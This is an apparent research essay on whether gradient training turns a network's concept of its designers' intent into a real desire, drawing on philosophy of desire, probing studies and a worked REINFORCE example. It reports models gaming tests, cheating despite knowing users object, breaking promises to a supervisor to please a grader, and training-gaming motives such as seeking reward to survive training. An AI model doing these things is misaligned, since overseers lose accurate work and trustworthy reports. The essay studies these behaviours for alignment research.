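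One problem critics raise for Papineau's theory is that people want things for which there has been no selection, such as burying a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. The coding agent's designers likewise ask for programs that nobody has written before. A defender can reply that we build new desires from concepts that got their content in older ones. The agent might have a single long-standing desire to do what its designers want, and combine it with a belief about what they want today.

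The other problem is that selection favours a whole chain of effects. A desire for food leads to movements, eating, the uptake of nutrients and then greater fitness, and it has arguably been selected for all of them. In the agent, a state leads to some text, a working program, satisfied designers, passing tests and a reward. Papineau answers that a desire's content is its most immediate effect at the level where the desire appears as an unanalysed part of the system. This may rule out nutrients as the content of hunger, but it is doubtful that it would make the designers' satisfaction the content of the agent's state.

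Even if it did, Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu suggests that this might be less reassuring than it sounds. The kimu are imaginary creatures, colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf and the kimu have no desire to see red, yet they would run towards a red flag planted among the snorf.

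Carolyn Price defends Millikan's verdict on the ground that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. Perhaps it is, but that does not make the kimu by the flag any safer. Similarly, training might select a state because it led to satisfied designers, while the state made the agent pursue "passed" reports. A theory like Millikan's could then credit the agent with a desire to satisfy its designers, even though the agent would still add the line about 7. Fixing a desire's content by past benefits is therefore compatible with behaviour that Christiano's definition of alignment was meant to exclude, since nobody would say that such an agent is *trying* to do what its designers want.

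Some philosophers deny that desires direct anything. *Pleasure and Desire* argues that a desire represents the value of an option, correctly or incorrectly, and that only the resulting intention has the function of changing the world. It also holds that every desire partly consists of a representation involving pleasure or displeasure. On that view, a pushmi-pullyu concept of intent would not be a desire, and whether a network could have desires would depend on whether it could represent pleasure in the right way. The designers might still be content with a network that reliably formed the right intentions.

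### Desire as a disposition to act

The most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines desire by action. In its usual version, a creature desires p if it is disposed to do whatever it *believes* will bring p about. Someone who wants a mango will go to the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where they think the mangoes are. The simplest version leaves out belief and requires only a disposition to act so as to bring p about, which would mean that people who stutter want to stutter.

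On this definition, the coding agent wants to do what its designers intend if it tends to take whatever steps it believes will achieve that. The definition does not mention reward, learning or history, so it applies to the released agent as it stands. Nor does it attribute to the kimu a desire that their behaviour contradicts. It also helps explain why a concept of intent could be so useful. An agent with this desire would need the concept to know what to do, so the concept would appear both in the content of its desire and in the beliefs that guide it.

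Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, which Pober describes, shows what the definition may leave out. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Most people would not say that he wants the radios on. Similarly, a network might have acquired a disposition to produce whatever its concept of intent points to, with nothing else we associate with wanting. This is close to the worry that training has produced only a habit, which the definition makes partly testable. If Radioman merely turns knobs, he will do nothing when a knob is broken, but if he looks for the plug, borrows a screwdriver and asks for help, "habit" is a poor description, even if he still feels nothing.

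Dennis Stampe gave a different counterexample, from tennis. A player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault may become nervous and serve in exactly that way. The belief causes the serve, but the player does not want to double-fault. Similarly, if a warning about a bug made the coding agent more likely to write that bug, it would be absurd to conclude that the agent wants the bug. Papineau and Millikan can handle such cases, since a belief about double faults does not have the function of producing them. The action theorist has to add a condition, perhaps that the disposition must hold across many means and circumstances.

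Goldstein and Levinstein are most cautious about whether language models have such dispositions. In the 2024 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they adopt Robert Stalnaker's view that belief and desire are defined in terms of each other. To desire P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P were true. They find good evidence that language models represent the world, and some evidence that they plan. In a bargaining game, for example, ChatGPT-3 made more generous offers after it had played the recipient. But small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute one stable goal to it.

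Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the variety. The second reply is more relevant here, although pleasing people and doing what they want are different goals. A model that aims to please its user might hide a failed test from them. Goldstein and Levinstein regard the evidence for beliefs and desires as inconclusive, but they expect it to improve, since researchers can inspect a network's internal states far more thoroughly than a person's.

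*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories imply that language agents can have beliefs and desires, including theories that define these states by behavioural and cognitive dispositions. It accepts that theories which tie them to the detailed workings of human psychology may imply otherwise. Chalmers would avoid the dispute over desire by speaking of goals, which even a thermostat can plausibly have, since it represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70. If the word "desire" is the only obstacle, the argument about AI can drop the word, but it still depends on the distinction between representing a temperature and aiming at one.

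### Telling a desire from a guiding belief

The theories differ on what a network would have to show for its concept of intent to count as more than a source of useful beliefs. On all of them, it is not enough that the concept affects the code, since a con artist's knowledge of the victim's wishes also affects the con artist's actions.

On the reward theory, the concept must affect what the network learns from an attempt, as well as the attempt itself. To test this, a researcher could keep the finished code the same and alter only the network's representation of what the designers wanted. If the learning signal changes accordingly, the representation is driving the learning. If the signal stays the same because a test script computes it, the concept at most guides a desire for something else. For the released agent to have the desire, the concept must still drive learning after release.

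The function-based theories require evidence about the past. The concept must have gained its influence because acting on it led to the designers getting what they wanted, so the informative parts of the training record are the tasks where passing the tests and giving the designers what they wanted required different actions. Examining the finished network could not replace that record, because on these theories two physically identical agents could want different things if their histories differed.

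The action-based theory allows tests of the agent as it is now. One test is to change what the agent believes its designers want and see whether it adopts unfamiliar means to the new end. Passing would distinguish it from Radioman, but the con artist would pass too. A second test is to remove whatever else the agent might be after, by convincing it that no tests will run and nobody will rate the result. Removing the other incentive is better than setting it against the designers' wishes, because an agent that cheats for a reward may still have a weaker desire to do as they intend. If the agent still adjusts its work to what it believes its designers want, that is good evidence that it wants to do what they intend. If it stops, its concept of intent was guiding a desire for something else.

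## Whether pretrained networks have a concept of what their designers intend

Presence, the premise that pretraining leaves a network with a state that indicates intent, is hard to assess until we settle what "intent" means. An instruction, the purpose behind it and the person's verdict on the result can all differ. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, use the example of someone who asks an assistant to "delete old documents to free up space". What this person intends could be any of four things:

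1. The literal instruction: delete documents that are old.
2. The wish behind it: free up space without losing anything they still need, such as files with no backup.
3. What they would approve on seeing the result: more free space, and nothing obviously missing.
4. What they would want on reflection: perhaps to pay for more storage and keep everything.

Suppose the assistant deletes the only copy of an old contract. It has followed the instruction but gone against the user's wish, even though the user may be pleased with the result for years before needing the contract.

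The argument about AI depends on reading intent as what a person wishes for. An agent that followed instructions to the letter would delete the contract, and one that sought approval could get it by hiding mistakes. An agent guided by what people would want on reflection might refuse requests they have every right to make. Christiano's phrase "what H wants it to do" fits the wish best, though it allows the other readings.

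It also matters whose wishes the network represents. Suppose a customer tells the coding agent to get the tests passing before a demonstration at noon and does not care how. The company that built the agent may not want it to fake results for anyone. The customer's and the company's wishes usually agree, because a company that sells an assistant mostly wants it to do what the customer wants. An internal state that tracked only the customer's wishes would therefore serve almost as well as one that tracked the company's, but it would not help when they conflicted. Most of the evidence from inside networks concerns users or fictional characters rather than designers.

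### Whatever the designers want

Suppose the designers currently want an explanatory comment above every function, and training rewards the agent for writing them. The agent might come to want comments, or it might come to want whatever the designers want and believe that, for now, they want comments. Philosophers would call the first desire *de re*, about the thing itself, and the second *de dicto*, about the thing under the description "whatever the designers want". The agent is intent-aligned only if it has the *de dicto* desire.

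An agent that wants to write comments and an agent that wants to do what its designers intend will produce the same code as long as the designers want comments. To tell the two desires apart, the designers can change what they intend and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. For example, the agent might learn after training that the designers now prefer no comments because comments go out of date too quickly. If it stops writing them, it did not simply want to write comments.

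During the test, nobody should reward the new style, since further rewards could also cause the switch by replacing one simple liking with another. The agent should be told what the designers now want, not ordered to do it, since it may merely have a habit of obeying orders. Even with these precautions, an agent that only pretended to want what the designers intend would pass unless they first removed its other incentives.

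### Why prediction should teach a network about intent

People often write to work out what somebody else wants. For example, someone on a programming forum may ask how to stop an error message from appearing. A good reply may ignore the question and explain how to repair the fault behind the message, because the person presumably wants a working program. A network that tracked only the literal question would give this reply too little probability. If the person then writes that this is not what they meant, the network gets further training on how instructions and wishes differ.

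However, a network that predicts well does not necessarily have a separate state for intent. John Wentworth makes this point about human values in the 2020 post *Alignment By Default*. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they did, so in a sense it would contain their values. But we couldn't point to the part that stood for those values without what Wentworth calls an embedding, a way of picking them out from everything else in the model. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest, yet real networks trained to predict do have simple embeddings of trees, often a single neuron or a direction in the activations.

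Wentworth explains this with the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that a wide range of predictive systems will converge on the same high-level concepts. A natural abstraction summarises the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. For example, a tree's presence may matter a good deal to things on the other side of a field, but the exact pattern of its bark makes almost no difference to them. A system that cannot track every molecule has to rely on such summaries. Wentworth gave "maybe a 70% chance" that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values, but was much less optimistic that later training would put that embedding to use.

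Wentworth later said that the post had communicated the claim badly. He thought that the things people care about, which he calls the *inputs* to human values, are likely to be natural abstractions, and he raised his estimate that both this claim and the hypothesis are true to at least 85%. He was agnostic about whether human values themselves are natural abstractions. The narrower claim about inputs supports the argument less than it may seem to, because a network could have simple concepts of friendship, liberty and pain and still have no single state that indicates how people would trade one against another.

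A pretrained network seems more likely to have a concept of intent than a concept of values. Wentworth doubts that values are a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. Intentions differ as well, but a network can handle them with one general concept, *what this person wants done*, and fill in the details from context. For example, it can work out that a customer wants a prime-checker to classify 7 as prime without a theory of the customer's values. Intentions also affect what people write in the next few sentences, so tracking them immediately improves a network's predictions.

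Still, this argument supports only a concept of what people in the text want, and the network's designers are hardly ever among those people during pretraining. The training text probably includes plenty about AI companies and their aims, but something still has to connect this knowledge to the network's own situation. The concept might also track the wrong thing. Forum users often write "thanks, that worked", so a network could predict much of what they say by tracking what they approve of rather than what they want.

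### Inferring what people leave unsaid

Some behavioural evidence comes from networks that have had only pretraining. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested the Olmo2 family, including intermediate pretraining checkpoints, on false-belief tasks. In these tasks, one character moves an item without another's knowledge, and the network has to predict where the second character thinks it is. Accuracy rose with network size. This is evidence that prediction alone can teach a network to track beliefs that differ from the facts, but it doesn't show that the network can track what someone wants, because the tasks are about where a character thinks an item is.

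Sirdeshmukh and Wetter directly tested whether fine-tuned agents act on users' unstated wishes. They wrote 205 scenarios in which a simple request has unstated requirements that the agent can discover by looking around. For example, a user in a medical appointment asks the agent to turn on Do Not Disturb, and probably still wants emergency contacts to get through. Another user asks it to forward an email thread to a new vendor, but wants the internal comments about pricing left out. An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every requirement. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3%.

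That figure understates how well these models infer ordinary wishes. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model did badly on it and at least one got it completely right, so they discarded every request that all the models understood. The failures are also hard to interpret, because an agent that deletes a file without checking for a backup may not represent that the user would mind, or it may represent this and delete the file anyway. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell which is the case.

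### Reading intent from activations

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations. If h is the list of activations, the probe learns a list of weights w and a number b, and computes

P(the writer wants criticism) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

The probe's weights define a direction, and the farther h lies along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the writer wanting criticism. If the probe is accurate on messages it was not trained on, the activations contain information about what the writer wants.

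Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, applied this method to people sharing something they had made. Each pair of messages ended with identical words, such as an announcement that a birdhouse was finished. In one message the sender had just said they were proud of it, and in the other they had asked for blunt criticism. Kwon read the activations just before the network would have replied. Kwon used 120 messages and eight phrasings of each wish, and always tested the probe on a phrasing left out of its training. A classifier that used only the words in the message scored 48%, which is no better than guessing. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, the probe scored 74% at the sixth layer and 100% at the twenty-fourth. The improvement with depth suggests that the network computes the wish and does not just copy it from particular words.

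The result most relevant to Presence comes from versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B that had been pretrained but not instruction-trained. The probe scored 99% on both, so at least in these networks, the information about what the sender wanted was there before fine-tuning.

The senders had arguably more or less stated their wishes, so Kwon also wrote messages that left the wish implicit. A sender who says the object is a birthday present for their mother probably wants appreciation, and one who is putting it in a portfolio probably wants scrutiny. Across six fine-tuned models, the probe scored 87% to 95%, against 65% for the classifier that used only words. The birthday messages are also warmer, so the probe might have been detecting warmth. When Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, it scored between 63% and 83%, better than guessing but much weaker than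 the main results.

This is good evidence that networks have an indicator of what a sender wants, but the indicator distinguishes only two wishes at a time, in most of the tests a wish for praise or a wish for criticism. To guide the coding agent, a concept of intent would have to cover an open-ended range of wishes, including ones nobody has had before. Kwon also reports the pretraining result only for wishes the sender had stated, so that result does not show that pretraining alone teaches a network to represent implicit ones.

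Other methods try to read richer contents. *CoSToM* (2026) uses two copies of the same language model. One reads a dialogue, and the researchers move its activations at a chosen layer into the other, which then answers questions about the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions. This allows far more than two answers, but the second copy can itself work out what people want, so a correct answer may be its own inference from the activations rather than something already explicit in them.

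### Why a probe does not show use

The researcher supplies a probe's weights, which are not part of the network. If a probe can tell from h what the sender wants, then h contains that information, but this doesn't show whether any later layer reads it. Similarly, a tree's rings record past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use them as a record. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes probes as testing whether information is present, whether or not the model uses it to predict. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also treats internal representations and mechanisms as separate levels of description. In Dretske's terms, a successful probe finds an indicator but doesn't show whether anything has recruited it.

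In Kwon's experiments, models sometimes represented a user's wish without acting on it. On the messages where the probe could identify the wish every time, Qwen2.5-3B respected a wish for recognition in only 65% of its replies and offered unrequested feedback in the rest. Two of the other five models had a similar gap, but the remaining three already respected the wish 82% to 93% of the time. All six represented the wish, but they differed in how much it affected their replies.

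To test whether a state *can* affect behaviour, researchers use steering, which means adding the state's direction to the activations and seeing what changes. Kwon first tried the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of message, at the layer where the probe worked best. This did not produce the intended behaviour, and amplifying the direction tended to produce more unsolicited feedback. Kwon then searched for a direction that worked and found one in the weights of a probe at a later layer. Steering along it raised the share of replies that respected the wish from 65% to 98%, and at full strength could also override an explicit request for criticism. Steering would have these effects if it changed the network's estimate of what the sender wanted, but also if it simply suppressed criticism. Kwon found that the direction was almost unrelated to the one for offering feedback,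 which is evidence against the simpler explanation but does not fully rule it out.

Steering can also work for reasons that have little to do with the concept of interest. Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, steered the small model Gemma-3-4B and raised its accuracy on 1,000 scenarios about characters' beliefs from 32.5% to 46.7%. Probes for 45 kinds of mental activity suggested that the steered model was processing more emotional content and doing less questioning. Steering may therefore have changed the model's general approach to the scenarios rather than a particular state that indicates what a character believes. Even when steering acts on the right state, that state may control behaviour only because a researcher has amplified it, so the result does not show that training gave it that control.

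### Models that know and cheat anyway

In METR's 2025 findings, o3 said ten times out of ten that its cheating did not follow the user's intention. This seems to show that o3 had a concept of intent, but that the concept did not control its behaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes more generally that AI systems cheat even though they know users do not want them to.

The effect of different instructions supports this reading. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's figures. The cheating rate was 80% with the original instructions, 80% when METR asked the model not to cheat, 70% when it asked the model not to "reward hack", and 95% when it asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. The figures are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a small number of runs, so the increase may be due to chance. But if mentioning the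 designer's intent were enough to make a concept of it control the model's behavior, the last instruction should have reduced the cheating.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, supports the same conclusion. In it, o3 had to speed up a program that trains a model, and in all ten runs it found a way to avoid doing the training. An added sentence saying that it could not just copy the reference model made no difference, and neither did a much longer and clearer prompt that forbade copying. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the cheating to three runs in ten. The warning added a penalty for cheating but no new information about what the designers wanted. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* also found that, of five models, o3 was the most prone to such behaviour, often after being told not to.

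Models other than o3 show the same pattern. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven newer agents data-analysis tasks with an optional shortcut. In one task, the agent has to predict a number for each record, and records from the same source, such as one user or device, appear in both the training data and the public test. The agent can get an excellent public score by looking up a source's earlier numbers, but this doesn't help on a hidden test with new sources. Overall, agents exploited a shortcut in 57.1% of runs. An explicit rule against doing so lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs where they cheated.

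However, a model can be aware of a shortcut without being aware that nobody wants it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the six, usually described the shortcut as a successful strategy. Results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also fit METR's conclusion less well. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on tests of hacking skill. When asked about it afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time, and often as allowed. AISI thinks that some of this may be genuine misunderstanding, and in those cases the network may never have represented the designers' wish correctly. In other cases a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then did it. So METR's conclusion is true of some models on some tasks, but does not describe all cheating. METR's *Documented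 AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention, including a number that METR believes happened in real use rather than in artificial tests.

All these studies infer what a model knows from what it writes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, instead changed what models believed about other people's wishes, so their experiment is close to the test of changing the intention midway. They trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what different parties preferred. In one version, OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty while the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means. In the other, these preferences were swapped. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so a model could not simply imitate them.

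The researchers then gave the models a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that wanted whatever the leadership wanted would break the promise more often when the leadership favoured finishing the task. A late checkpoint of o3, from a training run without safety training, did the opposite. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader favoured finishing and the leadership favoured honesty, and 9% of the time when these preferences were reversed. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

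The same method can give the opposite result. Højmark and colleagues trained a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, its coding style followed whatever the documents said the leadership preferred, even when the grader preferred something else. This is some of the best evidence that a network can represent its designers' wishes separately from those of users and graders, and that this representation can guide behaviour. But both models had been fine-tuned, so the result does not show that pretraining alone would have been enough.

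The late o3 checkpoint could make the same distinction. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, then made a commitment and broke it. It accurately represented what its designers wanted, but it acted on its belief about the grader. A network can therefore satisfy premise 1 without satisfying premise 2, and whether it satisfies both depends on how later training changes its use of the concept.

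## How gradient training gives an existing concept control over behaviour

Pretraining may leave the coding agent with a state that tracks what its designers want but has no effect on the code it writes. Fine-tuning could then give the state an effect by changing the weights that connect it to the agent's actions. The rule for changing these weights is simple enough to work through by hand in a small example.

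### What an update strengthens

Many of the reinforcement learning algorithms for language models build on one called REINFORCE. As Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, set it out, REINFORCE changes the weights in the direction

∇J = E[∇log π(y | x) · r(x, y)].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the network gives response y to prompt x, r is the reward for that response, and J is the average reward. ∇log π is the change to the weights that would most increase the probability of the response. The software samples a response from the network, computes this change, and applies it in proportion to the reward. E means that the software averages these changes over the network's responses.

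To see what this does to internal states, suppose the coding agent has only two options. Action A is to write the honest prime-checker, and action B is to add the line that returns "not prime" for 7. The agent has an intent state, which indicates what its designers want, and a tests-pass state, which indicates which action will pass the tests. The probability p that it chooses A is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w_i·Δi + w_t·Δt.

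Δi is how much more strongly the intent state favours A than B, and Δt is the same for the tests-pass state. Both are negative when the state favours B. The weights w_i and w_t determine how much influence each state has on the choice. The average reward is p·R_A + (1 − p)·R_B, and differentiating it gives the gradient for each weight:

p(1 − p) · ΔR · Δ,

where ΔR is R_A − R_B, and Δ is Δi or Δt.

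If a state favoured the action with the higher reward, ΔR and Δ have the same sign and the state's weight goes up; otherwise the weight goes down. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the agent is equally likely to take either action, and almost zero when it nearly always takes the same one.

This closely resembles the second step of Dretske's schema, in which learning makes a state a cause of movement because of what it indicates. But in Dretske's example a single state ends up controlling the rat, whereas the gradient strengthens *every* state that favoured the better-rewarded action, in proportion to how strongly it did so. If the agent also has a state that favours short functions, and the honest function happens to be shorter, that state gains influence too.

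### "Because it indicates intent"

The formula contains only activations, weights, probabilities and rewards, with no term for what the designers want. How, then, could a weight increase *because* a state indicates their intent?

The intent state's activations and the rewards go together because both depend on what the designers want. The designers wanted a prime-checker, so they wrote a description, from which the network computes its intent state, and tests, from which the software computes the reward. If they had wanted a function that finds even numbers, they would have written a different description and different tests, and a state that still favoured prime-checkers would have lost influence. The intent state gains influence because it indicates what the designers want, even though nothing in the update detects this relation. Similarly, nothing in the rat's brain had to detect the wiring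 between the light and the food.

This explanation works only where the tests match what the designers want. When a test has the wrong answer for 7, the intent state still correctly indicates what they want, and it loses influence as a result. Over a whole run, it would be more accurate to say that the state gained influence because it indicated what the designers wanted *and* the tests usually matched that.

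Hofmann and Schulte object that learning responds only to what occurred together, and their objection applies literally here. The software computes the update from the episodes that took place. What the intent state would have done if the designers had wanted something else helps us explain the run, but it doesn't affect the update.

### A hundred episodes

Suppose the agent trains on 100 episodes, and the tests are wrong in ten of them. Each state favours its action with a strength of 1, and the better action earns 1 and the other earns 0. Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 and p(1 − p) is 0.25.

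| Episodes | Intent state favours | Tests-pass state favours | Rewarded action | Gradient for w_i | Gradient for w_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 with correct tests | A | A | A | +22.5 | +22.5 |
| 10 with wrong tests | A | B | B | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| All 100 | | | | 20 | 25 |

Although one episode in ten lowers its weight, the intent state gains four-fifths as much influence as the other state. Multiplying these totals by a step size of 0.02 gives a w_i of 0.4 and a w_t of 0.5. The agent now chooses A in about 71% of the episodes with correct tests and 48% of those with wrong tests. If all the tests had been correct, both gradients would have been 25, and training would not have distinguished the two states.

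With further training, the intent state's weight levels off at about 1.1, where the upward pull of the 90 ordinary episodes balances the downward pull of the ten flawed ones, while the tests-pass state's weight keeps growing. If training continues without limit and the agent keeps trying both actions, the intent state's share of the total influence approaches zero. The agent then adds the extra line almost every time a test requires it.

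### When the intent state is stronger

A short training run has a very different result if the agent represents what its designers want more strongly than it represents whether the tests will pass. Suppose the intent state favours its action with a strength of 3. Its first gradient is 60 instead of 20, so w_i becomes 1.2, while w_t is still 0.5. In the flawed episodes, z is 1.2 × 3 − 0.5 = 3.1, and the agent chooses A about 96% of the time.

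In the flawed episodes, the agent has now almost stopped trying B, the action that would earn the reward. Nearly two-thirds of the time, it will get through ten of these episodes without choosing B once. Choosing A in them earns no reward, and in the simplest version of REINFORCE a reward of zero produces no update. The other 90 episodes keep strengthening both states. If training stops soon, the intent state keeps control, although the tests-pass state would have earned more reward.

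The protection is temporary. If the same average updates continue, the chance of A in the flawed episodes rises to about 98% and then starts to fall, because the ordinary episodes produce smaller and smaller updates while the occasional B is still rewarded. After somewhat more than a hundred further updates, the agent prefers B. So the same concept and rewards can produce an agent that follows intent or one that games the tests, depending on when the company stops training.

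Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can also make the best-rewarded response rare in a simpler setting, with one prompt and no weights shared between responses. In their example, the network at first needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best response. During training, the average reward keeps rising, but the probability of the best response becomes exponentially small. The gradient then almost vanishes, and recovery can take exponentially many steps. Penalising the network for departing from its pretrained behaviour does not prevent this, but penalising it for departing from a recent version of itself does, if that version is updated repeatedly.

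Huang and colleagues treat this as a fault to fix, because they assume that the best-rewarded response is the one people want. But in the flawed episodes cheating earns the most reward, so a better algorithm would find the cheat more reliably. Improvements in reinforcement learning could therefore remove an accidental protection for the intent state.

Experiments also support the idea that a strong state can beat a more accurate one. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained networks to classify artificial data using two features. They varied how reliably each feature predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it, for example by making one feature's signal larger. When the less reliable feature was easy enough to extract, networks with hidden layers relied on it too heavily. Linear models showed little of this bias, which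 fits the example above, where the advantage of strength eventually disappears. In real networks, which are not linear, the advantage might last longer. But the networks in these experiments learned from correct labels rather than trial and error. The easily extracted feature was also the shortcut, so strength protects intent only if the network can represent intent more easily than the shortcut.

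### Changing the concept itself

So far, training has changed only how much influence the intent state has. Real training also adjusts weights in earlier layers, which determine what makes the state active in the first place. In the example, the gradient for Δi itself is

p(1 − p) · ΔR · w_i.

At the start w_i is zero, so this is zero too, because changing a state that has no influence would not change the reward. Once the state has influence, each flawed episode pushes Δi down, towards favouring B. Training therefore begins to alter the concept of intent only after the concept has started to influence behaviour.

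The agent could therefore come to add the line about 7 for two reasons. Its intent state may still correctly indicate that the designers want an honest function, but have too little influence on the choice. Or the state may have kept its influence but come to indicate, wrongly, that the designers want the tests to pass by any means. In the second case the agent is intent-aligned but mistaken, like Christiano's assistant who buys apples.

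These two agents write the same code during training, but they should react differently to a correction. If the designers convince both agents that they never want special cases added to satisfy a faulty test, the mistaken agent should stop adding them and the indifferent one should carry on. The versions of o3 studied by METR and by Højmark and colleagues look mostly indifferent, since they could say what people wanted and still did something else. Some of the models that AISI questioned said their cheating was allowed, which could be either a mistaken belief or an excuse made up afterwards.

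A correction may fail, however, if training has changed the concept more deeply. Suppose the state that once tracked what the designers want now tracks whatever the tests accept, on every task. Telling the agent what the designers want might then have no effect on that state, so the agent would fail the correction test even though the original state still controlled its behaviour.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at 13 points during reinforcement learning on mathematics. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations down into features people can interpret, and kept these features fixed to compare the 13 points. Most of the change involved roughly ten features in the late layers. The features that became more active related to arithmetic symbols, new steps and answer formatting,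 while those that became less active related more to the content of the problem.

When Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the original model's activations, without any reinforcement learning, the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5% to 19%. The trained model scored 17.5%. They also examined 29 problems that a related model had solved only after training. The untrained version solved every one within 64 attempts.

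This suggests that short training runs mostly make existing features more active and leave the network's concepts largely unchanged. But formatting is much easier to change than a view of what someone wants, and none of the features was a concept of intent. Longer training also improved the model's reasoning somewhat, so the finding may not extend to the very long runs used to train current agents.

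### Selecting motives by their results

Adding up gradients is impossible for a network with billions of weights and many possible motives. Some AI safety researchers use a coarser method, the behavioral selection model, which treats training as a contest between "cognitive patterns", computations inside the network that influence its actions. A motivation is a pattern that favours whatever actions the system believes will lead to a certain outcome. To predict which motivations will gain influence, researchers diagram what the system's actions cause, such as passing tests, pleasing a rater and earning reward. They then look for motivations that would lead the system to act in ways that strengthen those same motivations.

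In the hundred episodes, a pattern that always did what the designers wanted would earn 90, and one that always passed the tests would earn 100. The model therefore predicts pressure towards the second. It also identifies other motivations that would earn the full 100:

- wanting reward itself, or something very close to it, such as being the version of the system that training strengthens;
- wanting something quite different in the long run, and seeking reward only so as to survive training and pursue that goal later;
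- a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce the rewarded behaviour, such as passing tests in coding tasks and flattering the user in conversation.

All of these would make the agent add the line about 7 during training, but they could lead to very different behaviour afterwards. An agent with a long-term goal of its own might try to gain power once it was in use, while one that cared only about passing tests might keep writing slightly dishonest code. The model is useful because it separates what training rewards from what the system wants.

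In this model, the highest-scoring motivation may not be the one that develops, because the result also depends on what the model's proponents call priors, meaning anything apart from reward that makes a motivation more or less likely to develop. A strong concept of intent left by pretraining would be one prior. Another is that a system may never try a rewarded behaviour, as in the example with the stronger intent state. Developers also test their systems and retrain or discard those that behave badly. This can favour systems with the intended motivation, but also systems that are good at hiding other motivations.

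The model has two gaps that matter for intent. Its single diagram of the whole training process may mislead if what a system learns at each step depends heavily on what it learned before. It also barely covers systems that think about their own motives and revise them. An agent that wants to do what its designers want might, on reflection, conclude that a certain reward was a mistake and treat it as one, whereas an agent that simply likes passing tests would have no reason to do so.

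### Selecting a character

According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining. Later training refines one of these, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. The persona selection model predicts that training the network on a response to a prompt will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond to that prompt in that way.

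This would explain, for example, why a model trained on archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states. Somebody who uses such names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century, so training apparently made the Assistant more like a person of that time.

If Marks and colleagues are right, training may bring out a whole character at once. A helpful person knows what others want and cares about it, so making the Assistant more like such a person could also give the concept of intent influence over its behaviour. A few rewards for cheating might then do more damage than the ten flawed episodes do in the worked example, because they would also be evidence that the Assistant is the kind of character who cheats.

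Some of the best evidence that fine-tuning gives existing states control over behaviour comes from a study of GPT-4o that Marks and colleagues describe. Researchers fine-tuned the model on narrow examples of bad behaviour, and it began to misbehave widely. They traced much of this to one internal feature. The misbehaviour increased when they strengthened the feature and decreased when they suppressed it. The same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text. A state that had indicated something about characters in text had come to control what the model itself did. Nobody has shown this for a concept of what the designers want, but that would be the same kind of change.

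Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the persona model will still hold as language models undergo more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any persona, since networks that started with random weights and no human examples have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. The more of it a language model undergoes, the more opportunity it has to develop goals that belong to no persona. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which a simple mechanism switches between personas. A coding agent might have one persona that understands that the test is faulty and another too careless to notice, and switch to the careless one whenever that earned more reward. It would then add the line about 7 without any persona intending to cheat.

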